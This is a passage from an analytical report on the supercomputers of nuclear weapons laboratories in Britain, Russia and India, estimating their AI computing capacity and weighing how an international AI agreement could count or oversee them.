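Another advertisement, for a *Senior HPC Software Engineer* at AWE, lists moving simulation codes "to new platforms" as a duty. The phrase would fit a purchase of GPUs, since programmers have to rewrite large parts of a code to run it on them, but it would fit a new kind of CPU nearly as well. The advertisement is undated.

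Official papers confirm that supercomputing matters to AWE but do not describe any machine. The UK government's *A National Endeavour* (2026) calls it critical to AWE's work and essential for three-dimensional simulation. AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), which covers the year to March 2025, mentions "numerous AI initiatives" in product development and running the business. These could range from neural networks that speed up physics codes to office chatbots.

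AWE publishes notices even for fairly small purchases. Recent ones include AWE's *Imaging Equipment* (2025), worth £480,000, and *Purchase of Specialist Precision Lathe System* (2025). For more sensitive work, it publishes an outline and shares the details only with approved suppliers. A notice on the Cabinet Office (2024) tender service lists an estimated value of £200 million for refitting an explosives building at Burghfield, AWE's other main site. To learn more, companies had to pass a security assessment and sign a non-disclosure agreement. A supercomputer costing tens of millions of pounds would normally call for at least an outline notice, but AWE could have used a security exemption or an existing contract.

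The lack of an announcement is still a change, because AWE let its suppliers publicize machines in 2014, 2017 and 2019, and its managers supplied quotations for the press releases. Since then the defence ministry has become more secretive about nuclear weapons. *The Compelling Case for Parliament to Scrutinise the UK’s Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026), by Nuclear Education Trust and British Pugwash, reports that the ministry published no annual update to Parliament on the nuclear deterrent in 2023 or 2024 and withheld the planned in-service dates of important upgrades. Both groups campaign for more scrutiny, but anyone can check whether an update appeared. AWE would therefore probably not announce a new computer even if it had bought one.

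AWE has very probably replaced Vulcan or is now replacing it, given the machine's age, the advertisement and the demands of a new warhead. The replacement probably includes accelerators, because most large simulation machines of the mid-2020s get most of their speed from GPUs. This is less certain, because AWE stayed with CPUs in 2019, when Livermore was already running the GPU-based Sierra, and France bought a large CPU partition as late as 2021. Money is unlikely to have been an obstacle, since the government put £225 million into Isambard-AI, about a tenth of AWE's annual revenue.

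### What the electricity bill can rule out

AWE's electricity use limits how large a secret supercomputer it could have been running. According to its annual report, AWE bought 142.8 gigawatt-hours for its main sites in the year to March 2025, an average of about 16 megawatts for everything from furnaces to offices. Vulcan probably accounts for about two megawatts, judging by EXA1-HF, which uses similar processors. AWE could not have been running anything like a leading AI company's training cluster, which draws hundreds of megawatts, unless it had a separate supply.

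The figures are much weaker evidence against a machine like France's. EXA1-HE also draws about two megawatts and has the capacity of roughly 2,700 H100s. AWE could have replaced Vulcan with a copy of EXA1-HE and increased its AI capacity more than a hundredfold while barely changing its electricity use.

AWE's electricity purchases rose by 12 gigawatt-hours that year, equal to a constant load of 1.4 megawatts, and AWE blamed higher electricity use for missing its carbon target. A new computer could explain the increase, but so could the large building program at Aldermaston. Purchases had also fallen by 5.5 gigawatt-hours the year before, so nearly half of the increase only made up for that drop. A machine that arrived after March 2025 would not appear in these accounts.

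### American help under the 1958 agreement

Britain depends on the United States for much of its nuclear force. It buys its Trident missiles from a shared American stock, and Astraea will fly in the same new re-entry vehicle as America's W93 warhead, according to TWZ's *How The U.K. Will Test Its New Nuclear Warhead*. The two governments cooperate on warheads under the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement, which allows them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, and to transfer non-nuclear components. Some of its provisions had to be renewed every ten years until an amendment removed that requirement in November 2024.

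The British government's summary of the agreement does not mention shared computing, but the agreement allows the two countries to exchange information, which could indirectly give Britain a good deal of the same benefit. American scientists could run a calculation that AWE needed and send the results, or share test data and material properties that AWE would otherwise have to compute. Either would let Britain manage with a smaller computer than France, which has no comparable partner for warhead design. This may partly explain why Vulcan was so modest, though no public source confirms it.

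British scientists might also use American machines. Even a small share of time would be valuable, since one per cent of El Capitan's time equals about four Vulcans at FP64 peak. NNSA (2025), the American nuclear weapons agency, announced two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, built with HPE and NVIDIA. There is no public evidence that AWE has time on any of these systems. Livermore disconnected Sierra from outside networks before starting weapons work on it, so British users would probably have to travel to the laboratory or ask American colleagues to submit their jobs.

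Britain's borrowed time on American computers matters less for an AI agreement than for warhead design. The computers are on American soil, and the United States would have to declare them no matter who was using them. American operators would also see a British training run, and the 1958 agreement, which covers atomic energy for mutual defence, is a poor legal basis for training a general-purpose AI model. Britain would find it much easier to use its own civil machines.

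AWE already has links to some of these. Its centre of excellence in scientific computing is at the Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre, part of the university that will host Britain's next national supercomputer. The Hartree Centre, a public laboratory in Warrington that helps industry use computing, is one of the partners. Its *AWE launches new centre of excellence in scientific computing* announces that AWE's research projects will have access to Hartree's facilities, and describes joint work on machine learning and on X-ray images of the inside of objects. The Hartree Centre's *High Performance Computing* page describes its own machine, which has 157 nodes with H100 GPUs. At the usual four per node, that is about 630 GPUs, with over thirty times Vulcan's capacity for AI. AWE would not put warhead codes on a machine it shares with businesses, but it could develop AI methods there on unclassified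 data and take them back to Aldermaston.

### Who owns AWE and who can question it

A private consortium of Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs ran AWE under contract until 1 July 2021, when the Ministry of Defence took full ownership. AWE's *The UK's Nuclear Defence Establishment* (2024) stresses that the company is still not part of the ministry and its employees are not civil servants. The ministry owns the sites, while AWE operates them and holds the nuclear licences. Whether an AI agreement covered the computers at Aldermaston might therefore depend on whether it applied to computers that a defence ministry owns or to those it operates.

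Because the ministry owns the infrastructure, AWE records spending on it as a running cost and not as an asset of its own. If AWE treats supercomputers the same way, its accounts would include the cost of a new one in more than £2 billion of annual program costs, without listing it separately.

Several parliamentary committees could ask about shared computing. The Commons Defence Committee can question ministers and officials. It reported on the Trident program every year from 1986 to 1994 but has looked at nuclear weapons less regularly since. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether public money is well spent, found in 2024 that parts of the military equipment plan were too secret for public scrutiny and that no committee had arrangements for examining them properly in private. In the Lords, the International Agreements Committee obtained a promise that the government would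 report on the 1958 agreement in its annual updates, now that the agreement no longer has to be renewed every ten years. If the government ever disclosed shared computing, it would probably do so in those updates.

The National Audit Office, which audits the ministry's accounts, has recently found serious faults in them, and its head qualified his opinion on the 2024–25 accounts on two grounds. Beyond the Vote's *Ministry of Defence Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2026), a summary of the resulting parliamentary inquiry, lists a £6.1 billion accounting error at AWE among the issues. A machine on the scale of Isambard-AI would cost less than 4 per cent of that sum. Auditors could trace such a purchase if they looked for it, but like France's Court of Audit, they would be assessing value for money. No auditor or committee is known to have asked what AWE's computers run.

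Unlike France, Britain lets a civil regulator into its weapons sites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses Aldermaston and Burghfield for safety. It kept Aldermaston under enhanced attention from 2013 to March 2025 because of ageing buildings and late replacements. A site inspector for defence weapons wrote the latest public report on AWE, which ONR distributes to a committee of local representatives (ONR, 2026). ONR does not answer to the defence ministry. The work and pensions department sponsored it until the summer of 2026, when the government transferred that role to the energy department (ONR, 2026).

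British officials already have practice in giving civil inspectors access to a warhead factory without publishing its secrets. International inspectors have no such access, since Britain's safeguards agreement covers only civil nuclear material. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's remit does not cover what AWE's computers calculate. The Ministry of Defence's cyber directorate audits AWE's computer systems every year to check that they are secure against attack.

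## Russia: the weapons institutes at Sarov and Snezhinsk

Two Russian institutes design nuclear warheads, and both run supercomputers. The older is the All-Russian Research Institute of Experimental Physics (VNIIEF) in Sarov, a closed town about 400 kilometres east of Moscow, where scientists made the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949. The Soviet government founded the second, the All-Russian Research Institute of Technical Physics (VNIITF), in 1955 at what is now Snezhinsk, in the Urals. Both belong to Rosatom, the state corporation that also runs Russia's nuclear power stations.

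There is less public evidence about Russia's weapons supercomputers than about Britain's, and it is older. The last firm speed figure for a Sarov machine dates from 2011. Russian specialists still give public talks about their software and networks, but they leave out the size of their computers. Much of the remaining evidence comes from court cases about American exports in the 1990s and about employees who mined cryptocurrency in 2017.

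### Sarov's petaflop machine

In March 2011 the news agency ITAR-TASS reported that Sarov had a new supercomputer with a peak of 1 petaflop/s and a sustained speed of 780 teraflop/s. insideHPC's *Russians Enter Petaflop Era with Rosatom Super* relayed the report and added that the machine appeared to use x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make. The sustained speed was presumably a Linpack score, since the report said the machine would rank 12th in the world. Rosatom never submitted the machine to TOP500, so TOP500 could not check either number.

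France's newest weapons computer at the time, Tera-100, was only about a third faster on Linpack than the Sarov machine. Sarov's was more than twice as fast as Russia's fastest declared computer, a 350-teraflop system at Moscow State University. Andrei Kokoshin, a member of parliament and former secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that the Sarov machine used the institute's own products and that institute specialists had written or adapted the main software. If the processors were x86, however, they were almost certainly American.

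Gizmodo, citing the BBC, still gave the same speed for Sarov in 2018, and FinTech Global's *Russian nuclear scientist fined $7,000 for using a super computer* reported it as 1,000 trillion "transactions" per second. Both figures probably come from the 2011 announcement. The machine would now be 15 years old, so the institute has almost certainly replaced it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes Sarov as home to Russia's most advanced supercomputers, but NTI took this from the institute's website and no longer updates its own page.

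### What Sarov needs and what it may have

The institute's specialists have been more open about the computer they would like. Rashit Shagaliev's 2022 keynote, *Актуальные проблемы и тенденции в развитии суперкомпьютерных вычислений*, lists the physics of nuclear explosions among Sarov's workloads, along with laser fusion, reactor safety and aerodynamics. Shagaliev then estimated the computing needed to simulate a fusion target, a small capsule of hydrogen fuel that lasers compress until it burns. The physics of such a target has much in common with the second phase of a weapon's operation.

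Shagaliev's calculation has a million points on the target's surface, a thousand along its radius, a thousand energy groups and about 2,000 directions in which particles can travel. That makes 2 × 10^15 combinations, each requiring about 2,000 operations per time step, so one step takes 4 × 10^18 operations. The simulation has 100,000 steps, for a total of 4 × 10^23 operations, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. He concluded that Sarov would need a computer of 1 to 2 exaflop/s. At 1 exaflop/s, the calculation would take just under five days, compared with about 16 years on the 2011 machine.

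Shagaliev did not announce a machine of that size, but his slides reported that Sarov's codes ran efficiently on tens of thousands of processor cores and would soon run on about a million. The Intel and Russian chips he discussed have a peak of roughly 40 gigaflop/s per core, so tens of thousands of cores would provide about 1 to 4 petaflop/s, and a million would provide about 40. This is weak evidence of the size of Sarov's computers, because a code may use only part of a machine, but it suggests that Sarov's simulations in 2022 ran on something much closer in speed to the 2011 machine than to an exaflop machine. France's EXA1-HF already had a peak of 31.8 petaflop/s.

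Shagaliev spoke again in September 2025, with his colleague Andrei Grebennikov. Their slides, *Актуальные задачи развития технологии высокопроизводительных вычислений* (2025), list both weapons institutes among the supercomputer centres available to Russian industry but give no speeds. The slides put Russia's share of the TOP500 total at 0.6 per cent, or about 70 petaflop/s. The Russian machines on that list belong mainly to companies such as Yandex and Sberbank, so the figure does not help estimate the weapons institutes' capacity.

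### Small-scale AI and an unusual computer

The AI work that Sarov describes in public would not need a large machine. Its engineering software, Logos, runs on 8,557 workstations in 283 Russian organisations, many of them defence companies. Recent versions can build surrogate models to replace slow simulations, and one of the methods uses a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that is usually small. The slides do not mention large language models.

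Researchers at Sarov are also developing processors that calculate with laser light instead of electronic circuits. A prototype from 2023–2024 passes images through a single optical layer that acts as a fixed neural network. It recognised up to 95 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard beginner's test on which ordinary software exceeded 99 per cent in the 1990s. A five-layer version can process up to 10,000 small images a second, and the team wants to use it to find objects in satellite photographs.

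Shagaliev and Grebennikov also show a design for a hybrid computer with up to 1 petaflop/s of conventional capacity and up to 100 exa-operations per second of optical capacity. If an AI agreement counted optical operations the same as conventional ones, this machine would count as about 100,000 H100s. But the optical part probably could not train a general-purpose model, because it performs one fixed type of calculation at low precision. A definition of computing capacity would have to exclude such devices or discount them heavily.

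The optical work is part of the research program of the National Centre for Physics and Mathematics, which Rosatom has been building in Sarov since August 2021 on Vladimir Putin's instructions. Kommersant's *НЦФМ — 5 лет* (2026), a feature produced jointly with Rosatom, includes AI among the technologies under development there. The weapons institute leads the optical project with a university and a civil research institute as partners, so civil and military work overlap here, as they do at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

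### Snezhinsk

VNIITF, the institute at Snezhinsk, has published even less about its machines. It supervises its warheads from design to dismantlement, according to its own presentation, VNIITF (2022), so it presumably needs the same kinds of simulation as Sarov. In February 2024 Artyom Karpeev lectured on supercomputing at the institute's winter school. His slides, *Высокопроизводительные вычисления для решения современных задач математической физики* (2024), give the number of nodes in each of the world's five fastest computers, and the floor area, electricity use and price of Roadrunner, a petaflop machine that America's Los Alamos weapons laboratory retired in 2013. They describe VNIITF as one of the best places in Russia to work at the forefront of the field, but don't give the speed of its own machine.

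Karpeev described computers that combine CPUs and GPUs as the main direction of development. His institute clearly understands the technology, but this isn't evidence that it has many of the chips.

The institute's newspaper, *Ядерная точка RU* (2022), reported in January that a regional centre for supercomputer modelling was about to open in Snezhinsk. It would train engineers from defence companies and run calculations for them, using only Russian software. The deputy director for information technology said the equipment was already in place, but gave no figures for it. The centre has a similar purpose to France's CCMD and would raise the same question about how far a military exemption should extend.

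The only specific computers that public records place at Snezhinsk may be four American servers from 1996.

### How American computers reached both institutes

IBM's Moscow subsidiary began negotiating with the Sarov institute, then called Arzamas-16, in early 1995. A Russian company, Jet InfoSystems, acted as the institute's agent. According to a US Justice Department statement reprinted in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), IBM applied in February 1996 for an American licence to export a parallel computer, the RS/6000 9076-304. IBM planned to ship the machine from Germany, so it also needed a German licence. In May the German government told IBM it would refuse one.

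At about the same time, the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet InfoSystems, about a network of smaller RS/6000 computers joined by fast switches. It arranged for Sarov staff to see a similar network at a Japanese government facility. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers and two switches for about $1.5 million, knowing that they would go to the weapons laboratory. It had not applied for an American licence for this sale. IBM shipped the equipment to a freight forwarder in the Netherlands, and it reached Sarov by truck in early October.

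In mid-October the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not grant the original licence at that time. An IBM employee still helped to install the 16 computers in November. Ofort then ordered another machine for Sarov, a 9076-308 worth about $600,000 with its accessories. It left the Netherlands in February 1997.

According to Miller's *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (1998), the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters that the computers were for oil-field research. It pleaded guilty to 17 charges on 31 July 1998 and received the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million. The Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) also lists a $171,000 civil penalty and a two-year export ban, which the bureau suspended.

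Silicon Graphics, a California company, exported Power Challenge servers to the Snezhinsk institute on 22 September 1996 and shipped extra memory on 5 January 1997, according to a 2001 charging letter from the Bureau of Export Administration. The bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced the company's guilty plea in January 2003. In that announcement, it referred to four Challenge L systems and dated both shipments to 1996. The charging letter is probably more reliable on the dates because it gives exact days.

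Silicon Graphics paid a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil penalty of $182,000, which also covered violations involving other countries. By then the servers were more than six years old. Each could perform 4.4 billion operations per second when fully expanded, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

According to Silicon Graphics (1997), the Snezhinsk institute had declared peaceful purposes for the servers: modelling radioactive water pollution, modelling the atmosphere and researching nuclear power safety. The company also said it had not known that the site was nuclear, although a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters had listed the site's product as "development of nuclear weapons". Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, contradicted the declared purposes in January 1997, when he told reporters that Russia would use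 the computers to simulate nuclear explosions and design warheads.

Mikhailov also said that Russia had imported an IBM 9076-series machine. According to the American records, this machine did not leave the Netherlands until February, so he either announced it early or meant the network already in Sarov.

Russia refused to return the IBM computers. It said American negotiators had promised it access to supercomputers in return for signing the test-ban treaty, but the Clinton administration denied making such a promise. The two governments settled the dispute in September 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*, Russia moved the 16 computers from the weapons laboratory to a civilian "open computing center". The article does not mention the seventeenth machine.

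A single H100 is thousands of times faster than the 16-machine network, but the way the institutes bought these computers is still relevant to AI agreements. Both sales went through intermediaries, and the declared civil uses did not show what the institutes intended. An agreement that relied on a buyer's stated purpose would have the same weakness. The settlement is also a rare example of a nuclear-armed state agreeing to move computers out of a weapons laboratory, though Sarov had already had nearly three years to use them.

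### The cryptocurrency case

On 9 February 2018 the Sarov institute announced that employees had tried to use its computing equipment to mine cryptocurrency. Miners run repetitive calculations to validate transactions and receive digital coins in return. AFP's *Russians held for 'mining bitcoin' at top nuclear lab* (2018) reported that a spokeswoman told the Interfax news agency the institute had stopped them "in time". Court materials later showed that the employees had mined from May to September 2017, mostly at night.

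The Sarov city court convicted three men in autumn 2019. It fined Denis Baykov 450,000 roubles, about $7,000, and gave Andrei Shatokhin a four-year suspended sentence. It sentenced Andrei Rybkin to three years and three months in a penal colony for offences that included illegal access to computer data and spreading a harmful program, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019).

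Most headlines said that the men had mined cryptocurrency on one of Russia's most powerful supercomputers, but Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) quotes the court's press service as saying that they used unused work computers over the institute's local network. That account came after the investigation, so it deserves more weight than the first reports. Some of these computers may still have been part of a cluster.

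The estimated damage also suggests a fairly small operation. Meduza puts it at just over a million roubles. If all of that was electricity, at a typical industrial price of 3 to 4 roubles per kilowatt-hour, the miners drew an average of 70 to 90 kilowatts over the five months. A petaflop machine of 2011 would have needed a megawatt or more, so the miners probably used only a small fraction of the site's capacity, although the court may have calculated the damage differently.

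It is unclear how the institute caught the bitcoin miners. The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab* reports that the institute's supercomputers are on a network isolated from the internet. OFM's *Russian scientists arrested for 'Bitcoin mining plot'* (2018) says that an attempt to connect one of them to the internet alerted the security department. According to FinTech Global, a defence lawyer said the men had written software to avoid detection.

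If OFM is right, the institute detected the miners' connection rather than their calculations. Miners have to exchange data with the outside world regularly to receive new work and report results. Someone training an AI model could bring in the data once and carry the finished model out on a disk, so the institute might not detect them the same way. A large training run would be harder to hide in other ways, because it would occupy many fast processors for weeks and delay other people's jobs.

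The case shows that insiders at one of Russia's most secret sites could divert idle computers for months. An AI agreement would have to deal with the harder problem of a training run ordered by the institute's own management. The security department would have no reason to stop it and would probably help conceal it from foreigners.

### Chips since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off legal exports of advanced chips to Russia. The weapons institutes had faced tighter controls since 1997, when the United States put both on its Entity List soon after the IBM and Silicon Graphics sales.

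Sarov had already begun adapting its software to a Russian processor, the Elbrus-8SV. Shagaliev compared a node of four Elbrus chips with one of two Intel Broadwell chips, a type from 2016. Their theoretical peaks were almost identical, at about 1.15 teraflop/s, but the original Logos code ran on the Elbrus node at an average of only 17 per cent of its speed on the Intel node. After programmers optimised the code, one kind of structural calculation reached 59 per cent, against the project's target of 60. At 60 per cent, Sarov would still need more than three Elbrus chips to replace one six-year-old Intel chip.

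Elbrus also depended on a foreign chipmaker, Taiwan's TSMC, which stopped supplying Russia in 2022. Shagaliev and Grebennikov acknowledged in 2025 that sanctions limited access to foreign plants. They noted that supercomputer processors were moving to manufacturing processes of 2 to 5 nanometres. Smaller numbers generally mean denser and more efficient chips.

Sarov's own hardware projects would not close that gap. The institute is developing a 28-nanometre network chip for linking processors, with a capacity of 200 gigabits per second. This would be fast enough for a useful AI cluster, and the plan is to reach 800 gigabits by 2030, but a network is of little use for AI training without accelerators to connect. CNews' *Создатели российской атомной бомбы построят установки для производства чипов* (2026) reports that Sarov is also designing a machine for etching silicon wafers up to 200 millimetres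 across, to replace imported equipment. Factories make advanced AI chips on 300-millimetre wafers, so this equipment is for older kinds of chip.

Civil organisations in Russia have obtained much better chips. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international research centre at Dubna, near Moscow, upgraded its Govorun supercomputer in July 2025. JINR announced in *Performance of Govorun Supercomputer for AI tasks increased by more than third* (2025) that the Russian company RSC had installed two new servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100s, raising the machine's peak to 2.2 petaflop/s. NVIDIA began shipping the H100 in volume in the second half of 2022, after the export ban, so the chips very probably reached Dubna through resellers without an American licence.

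Other suppliers were offering recent foreign hardware. At a meeting in Moscow that month, Valery Yegorshev of the company Cognitar presented Supermicro servers and AMD's latest Turin processors for AI in Russian science (*Новое поколение вычислительного оборудования для искусственного интеллекта в научных исследованиях*, 2025), though this doesn't prove that anyone delivered them. A year later, CNews' *В НИУ ВШЭ появится суперкомпьютер для работы с ИИ* (2026) reported that a Moscow university was preparing a second supercomputer, mainly for AI. Russian organisations are still building AI machines, though mostly on a far smaller scale than the leading American companies.

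None of this shows that Sarov or Snezhinsk has any H100s. RSC, which built the Dubna servers, is on Sarov's list of potential customers for its network chip, but that doesn't show that RSC supplies Sarov with GPUs. Still, if Russia can get 16 H100s to a physics institute, it could get some to its weapons laboratories, which have more money and a higher priority. It would be surprising if they had none. It is impossible to tell from the public evidence whether they have dozens or thousands, and the difference would determine whether an AI agreement would need to account for them.

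Foreign governments would also find these chips harder to count than France's, because the manufacturer may lose track of a chip sold through several resellers long before it reaches Russia.

### Who controls the institutes

Russia's president appoints the head of Rosatom, which manages both institutes as state enterprises. The armed forces are the customer for the warheads. Senior officials have pushed for more simulation in conventional weapons development. The 2025 slides cite a letter from Andrei Belousov, the defence minister, and an instruction from Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister. Like French ministers, these officials could find out what the computers do but have little reason to ask.

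The security services pay closer attention to how people use the computers. The Federal Security Service (FSB) handles cases such as the mining case, and a separate federal agency certifies products that protect secret information. That agency has approved Aramid, an operating system developed at Sarov that runs on more than 200 supercomputers. Most of these must be small, since Russia has only a handful of machines on the TOP500 list. Aramid might eventually make it easier to collect similar usage records across much of Russia's defence industry, but foreign inspectors would have to trust software written by a weapons laboratory.

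Independent scrutiny is much weaker in Russia than in France or Britain. Sarov and Snezhinsk are closed towns, and outsiders need a permit to enter. Russia's parliament approves much of the defence budget in secret. The Accounts Chamber, the state auditor, can examine Rosatom's spending, but no published audit appears to cover the weapons institutes' computers. The Sarov court revealed more about the computers' misuse than any auditor has, and only because the state chose to prosecute.

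Foreigners have worked inside Sarov, where the institute began taking part in American programs to protect nuclear materials in 1995 and served as a demonstration site for them. NTI still lists Los Alamos, Livermore and France's military applications directorate as research partners, but most of the American work had ended by 2015. International nuclear inspectors have no right to enter the weapons institutes, because Russia's safeguards agreement covers only civil facilities that Russia chooses to offer.

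## India: Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and the defence laboratories

The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), at Trombay in Mumbai, designs the nuclear part of India's warheads. It also designs power reactors, makes isotopes for cancer treatment and breeds new varieties of groundnut and banana. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), an arm of the defence ministry, builds the missiles and runs its own computers.

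BARC has announced the speed of a more recent machine than either Russian institute has. But it has not dated the machine or identified its chips, and no official source describes what weapons work, if any, BARC's computers do.

### American refusals and the Indian response

American export controls kept most supercomputers out of India in the 1980s. BARC recalled in a December 2000 newsletter that sanctions had made it hard to buy even ordinary fast computers. The one supercomputer India got from the United States was a Cray X-MP for weather forecasting, and India's science department had to agree that no other organisation would use it.

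The government responded by paying for several rival projects. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a civil body in Pune, built the PARAM line of computers. ANURAG, a defence laboratory in Hyderabad, an aeronautical laboratory and a telecommunications centre started projects too. BARC planned to use whatever these projects produced, but after two or three years none of the machines met its scientists' needs. BARC then started its own project, and the first ANUPAM computer, with four processors, was ready in December 1991.

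BARC saved time by buying standard parts and concentrating on the software that made them work together. It used Intel processors at first, then Alpha workstations and ordinary Pentium PCs joined by commercial network switches. The chips were all American, so the export controls had kept complete supercomputers from BARC but not the parts for building one. American conditions had also kept BARC from using the national weather centre's Cray for about a decade. In September 1999 BARC supplied the centre with an ANUPAM, and *The Evolution of ANUPAM Supercomputers* (Apte, Mundada and colleagues, 2008) reports that an ANUPAM replaced the Cray there.

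The restrictions eased for civil buyers before they eased for BARC. Around 2010 Srikumar Banerjee, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, still cited an "embargo against us" to explain why India built its own machines (Deccan Herald's *DAE unveils supercomputer*). In 2015 Cray installed India's first petaflop machine at a civil university in Bangalore, as the company announced in HPCwire's *Cray Installs India's First Petaflop Supercomputer at the Indian Institute of Science*. The United States removed BARC from its Entity List only in January 2025, after more than a quarter of a century, and its rules still restrict exports for nuclear-weapons work.

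A refusal to sell AI chips today would probably hurt BARC more than the refusal to sell supercomputers did. A cluster of PCs was a tolerable substitute for a Cray in the 1990s, but there is no comparably cheap substitute for accelerators in AI training. India doesn't make its own accelerators. PIB's *National Supercomputing Mission* (2025), a background paper from the government's press office, acknowledges that the country has relied heavily on imported processors, memory and accelerators.

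### PARAM and the claim that it was purely civil

C-DAC's executive director, Raj Kumar Arora, told Computerworld in 2002 that no defence organisation in India used a PARAM. He described C-DAC's research as civilian, "not for defense and nuclear applications", and said some defence organisations had their own supercomputer projects. He didn't name them, but ANURAG's project fits the description.

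Arora had good reasons to stress this. His newest machine, PARAM Padma, used IBM processors, and C-DAC was developing other technology with IBM. The United States had just raised the limit on computers exported to India to 190,000 MTOPS, an older export-control measure of speed, and Arora put Padma at about 500,000. C-DAC could build a machine more than twice as fast as the limit, but only while the United States let it have the chips, and a known defence customer might have put that access at risk.

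His statement also covered only machines installed in India. C-DAC had sold seven of its 52 machines abroad, four of them to Russia. He didn't say whether defence scientists ever used a PARAM at a civil institute. Still, no public evidence contradicts him, and BARC had little need for PARAM once it had ANUPAM.

### The ANUPAM machines

| Year | Machine | Processors | Announced speed |
|---|---|---|---|
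| 1991 | ANUPAM-860/4 | 4 Intel i860 | 30 megaflop/s |
| 1995 | ANUPAM-860, 64 nodes | 64 Intel i860 | 400 megaflop/s |
| 1998 | ANUPAM-Alpha/10 | 10 Alpha nodes | 1.5 gigaflop/s |
| 2000 | ANUPAM-Pentium III/16 | 16 Pentium PCs | 3.5 gigaflop/s |
| 2003 | ANUPAM-Xenon | 128 | 202 gigaflop/s |
| by 2008 | ANUPAM-Ajeya | 1,152 cores | 9 teraflop/s |
| 2010–11 | ANUPAM-Adhya | 4,608 cores | 47 teraflop/s |
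| 2012 | ANUPAM-Aggra | 8,160 cores and 80 GPUs | 150 teraflop/s |
| 2016 | ANUPAM-Aganya | 6,440 cores and 20 GPUs | 270 teraflop/s |
| not announced | ANUPAM-Atulya | not announced | 1.35 petaflop/s |

A megaflop/s is a million operations per second and a gigaflop/s is a billion. The speeds up to 2000 and those of Ajeya and Atulya come from BARC's own publications. The others come from secondary lists, which draw on BARC's newsletters and its directors' speeches and don't always specify whether a speed is peak or measured. The 2003 figure is roughly consistent with Rediff's *BARC's supercomputer 6000 times faster* (2003), which reported that BARC's new machine was more than 6,000 times faster than the first ANUPAM, implying at least 180 gigaflop/s.

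Claims about which Indian computer was fastest are less reliable. BARC described its first ANUPAM as about five times faster than other supercomputers then available in India. Computerworld lists the first PARAM, also from 1991, at 1 gigaflop/s, more than thirty times ANUPAM's 30 megaflop/s. The PARAM figure is presumably a peak, whereas BARC's is a sustained speed on users' own jobs. ANUPAM's four Intel chips had a combined peak of 320 megaflop/s, so BARC's users got less than a tenth of the hardware's theoretical speed.

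Atulya is the fastest ANUPAM that BARC has announced. *Electronics Instrumentation & Computers*, an undated BARC web page, gives its Linpack speed. Atulya is five times as fast as the 2016 machine, so it must be newer. It is slightly faster than Tera-100, which France's weapons laboratory installed in 2010, but EXA1-HE is about 67 times as fast as Atulya.

Atulya is also unremarkable by Indian standards. The government's National Supercomputing Mission, which equips universities and research institutes, had 40 systems with a combined 68 petaflop/s in September 2026, according to IANS's *India’s supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). That is an average of 1.7 petaflop/s each, and Atulya's speed equals about 2 per cent of the total. A year earlier, the mission had 37 systems with a combined 40 petaflop/s, according to PIB's *National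 Supercomputing Mission Powers India’s Research Ecosystem with 37 Systems, 40 Petaflops* (2025), so three more systems seem to have added 28 petaflop/s. C-DAC had been planning a 20-petaflop machine in Bangalore, which would account for most of the increase.

BARC may have a faster computer than Atulya by now. Its director gives an address every October that lists the year's achievements, and neither the 2024 nor the 2025 address mentions a new supercomputer. The 2024 address mentions even a small hydroelectric unit that was generating up to 7.5 kilowatts, so the director would probably have mentioned a large new civil computer. The director would probably not have mentioned one for weapons work, since neither address mentions weapons. The 2024 address also describes its list as a very small part of BARC's activities.

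Outsiders are also less likely to hear about a purchase by BARC than about one by the French or British laboratories. BARC assembles its own machines, so no vendor announces them, and an order for several hundred ordinary servers doesn't look much like a supercomputer purchase. The Institute for Plasma Research, a fusion institute under the same department, is more open. It has a 1-petaflop machine from July 2019 and a separate GPU system for AI and other work, which it says runs at 10 petaflop/s in mixed precision and started in April 2024. BARC's silence about Atulya's date and chips is therefore not just the department's usual practice.

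Atulya's chip type is unknown, which matters most for estimating its AI capacity. BARC has used GPUs since at least 2012, but judging by their core counts, the ones in Aggra and Aganya predate NVIDIA's introduction of fast FP16 arithmetic. If Atulya gets most of its speed from newer GPUs, it could have many times the AI capacity of a CPU machine with the same Linpack score. At a workshop in April 2023, BARC's then director, Ajit Kumar Mohanty, called for computing based mainly on combined CPUs and GPUs, and on quantum computers (BARC).

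The AI work that BARC describes publicly would run on modest hardware. It includes machine learning, image processing and using AI tools to design a protein that binds to a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. BARC also lists cryptanalysis, or code-breaking, among its research areas, and this can take a lot of computing. Even a large purchase of GPUs would therefore not prove that BARC was training AI models or designing warheads.

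### Whether ANUPAM has designed weapons

After the tests of May 1998, the magazine Outlook India reported that BARC scientists had simulated hundreds of nuclear explosions since India's first test in 1974. It said they had run these simulations on ANUPAM and used it to help design a variety of weapons. But ANUPAM did not exist until the end of 1991, so it can't have run any simulations before then.

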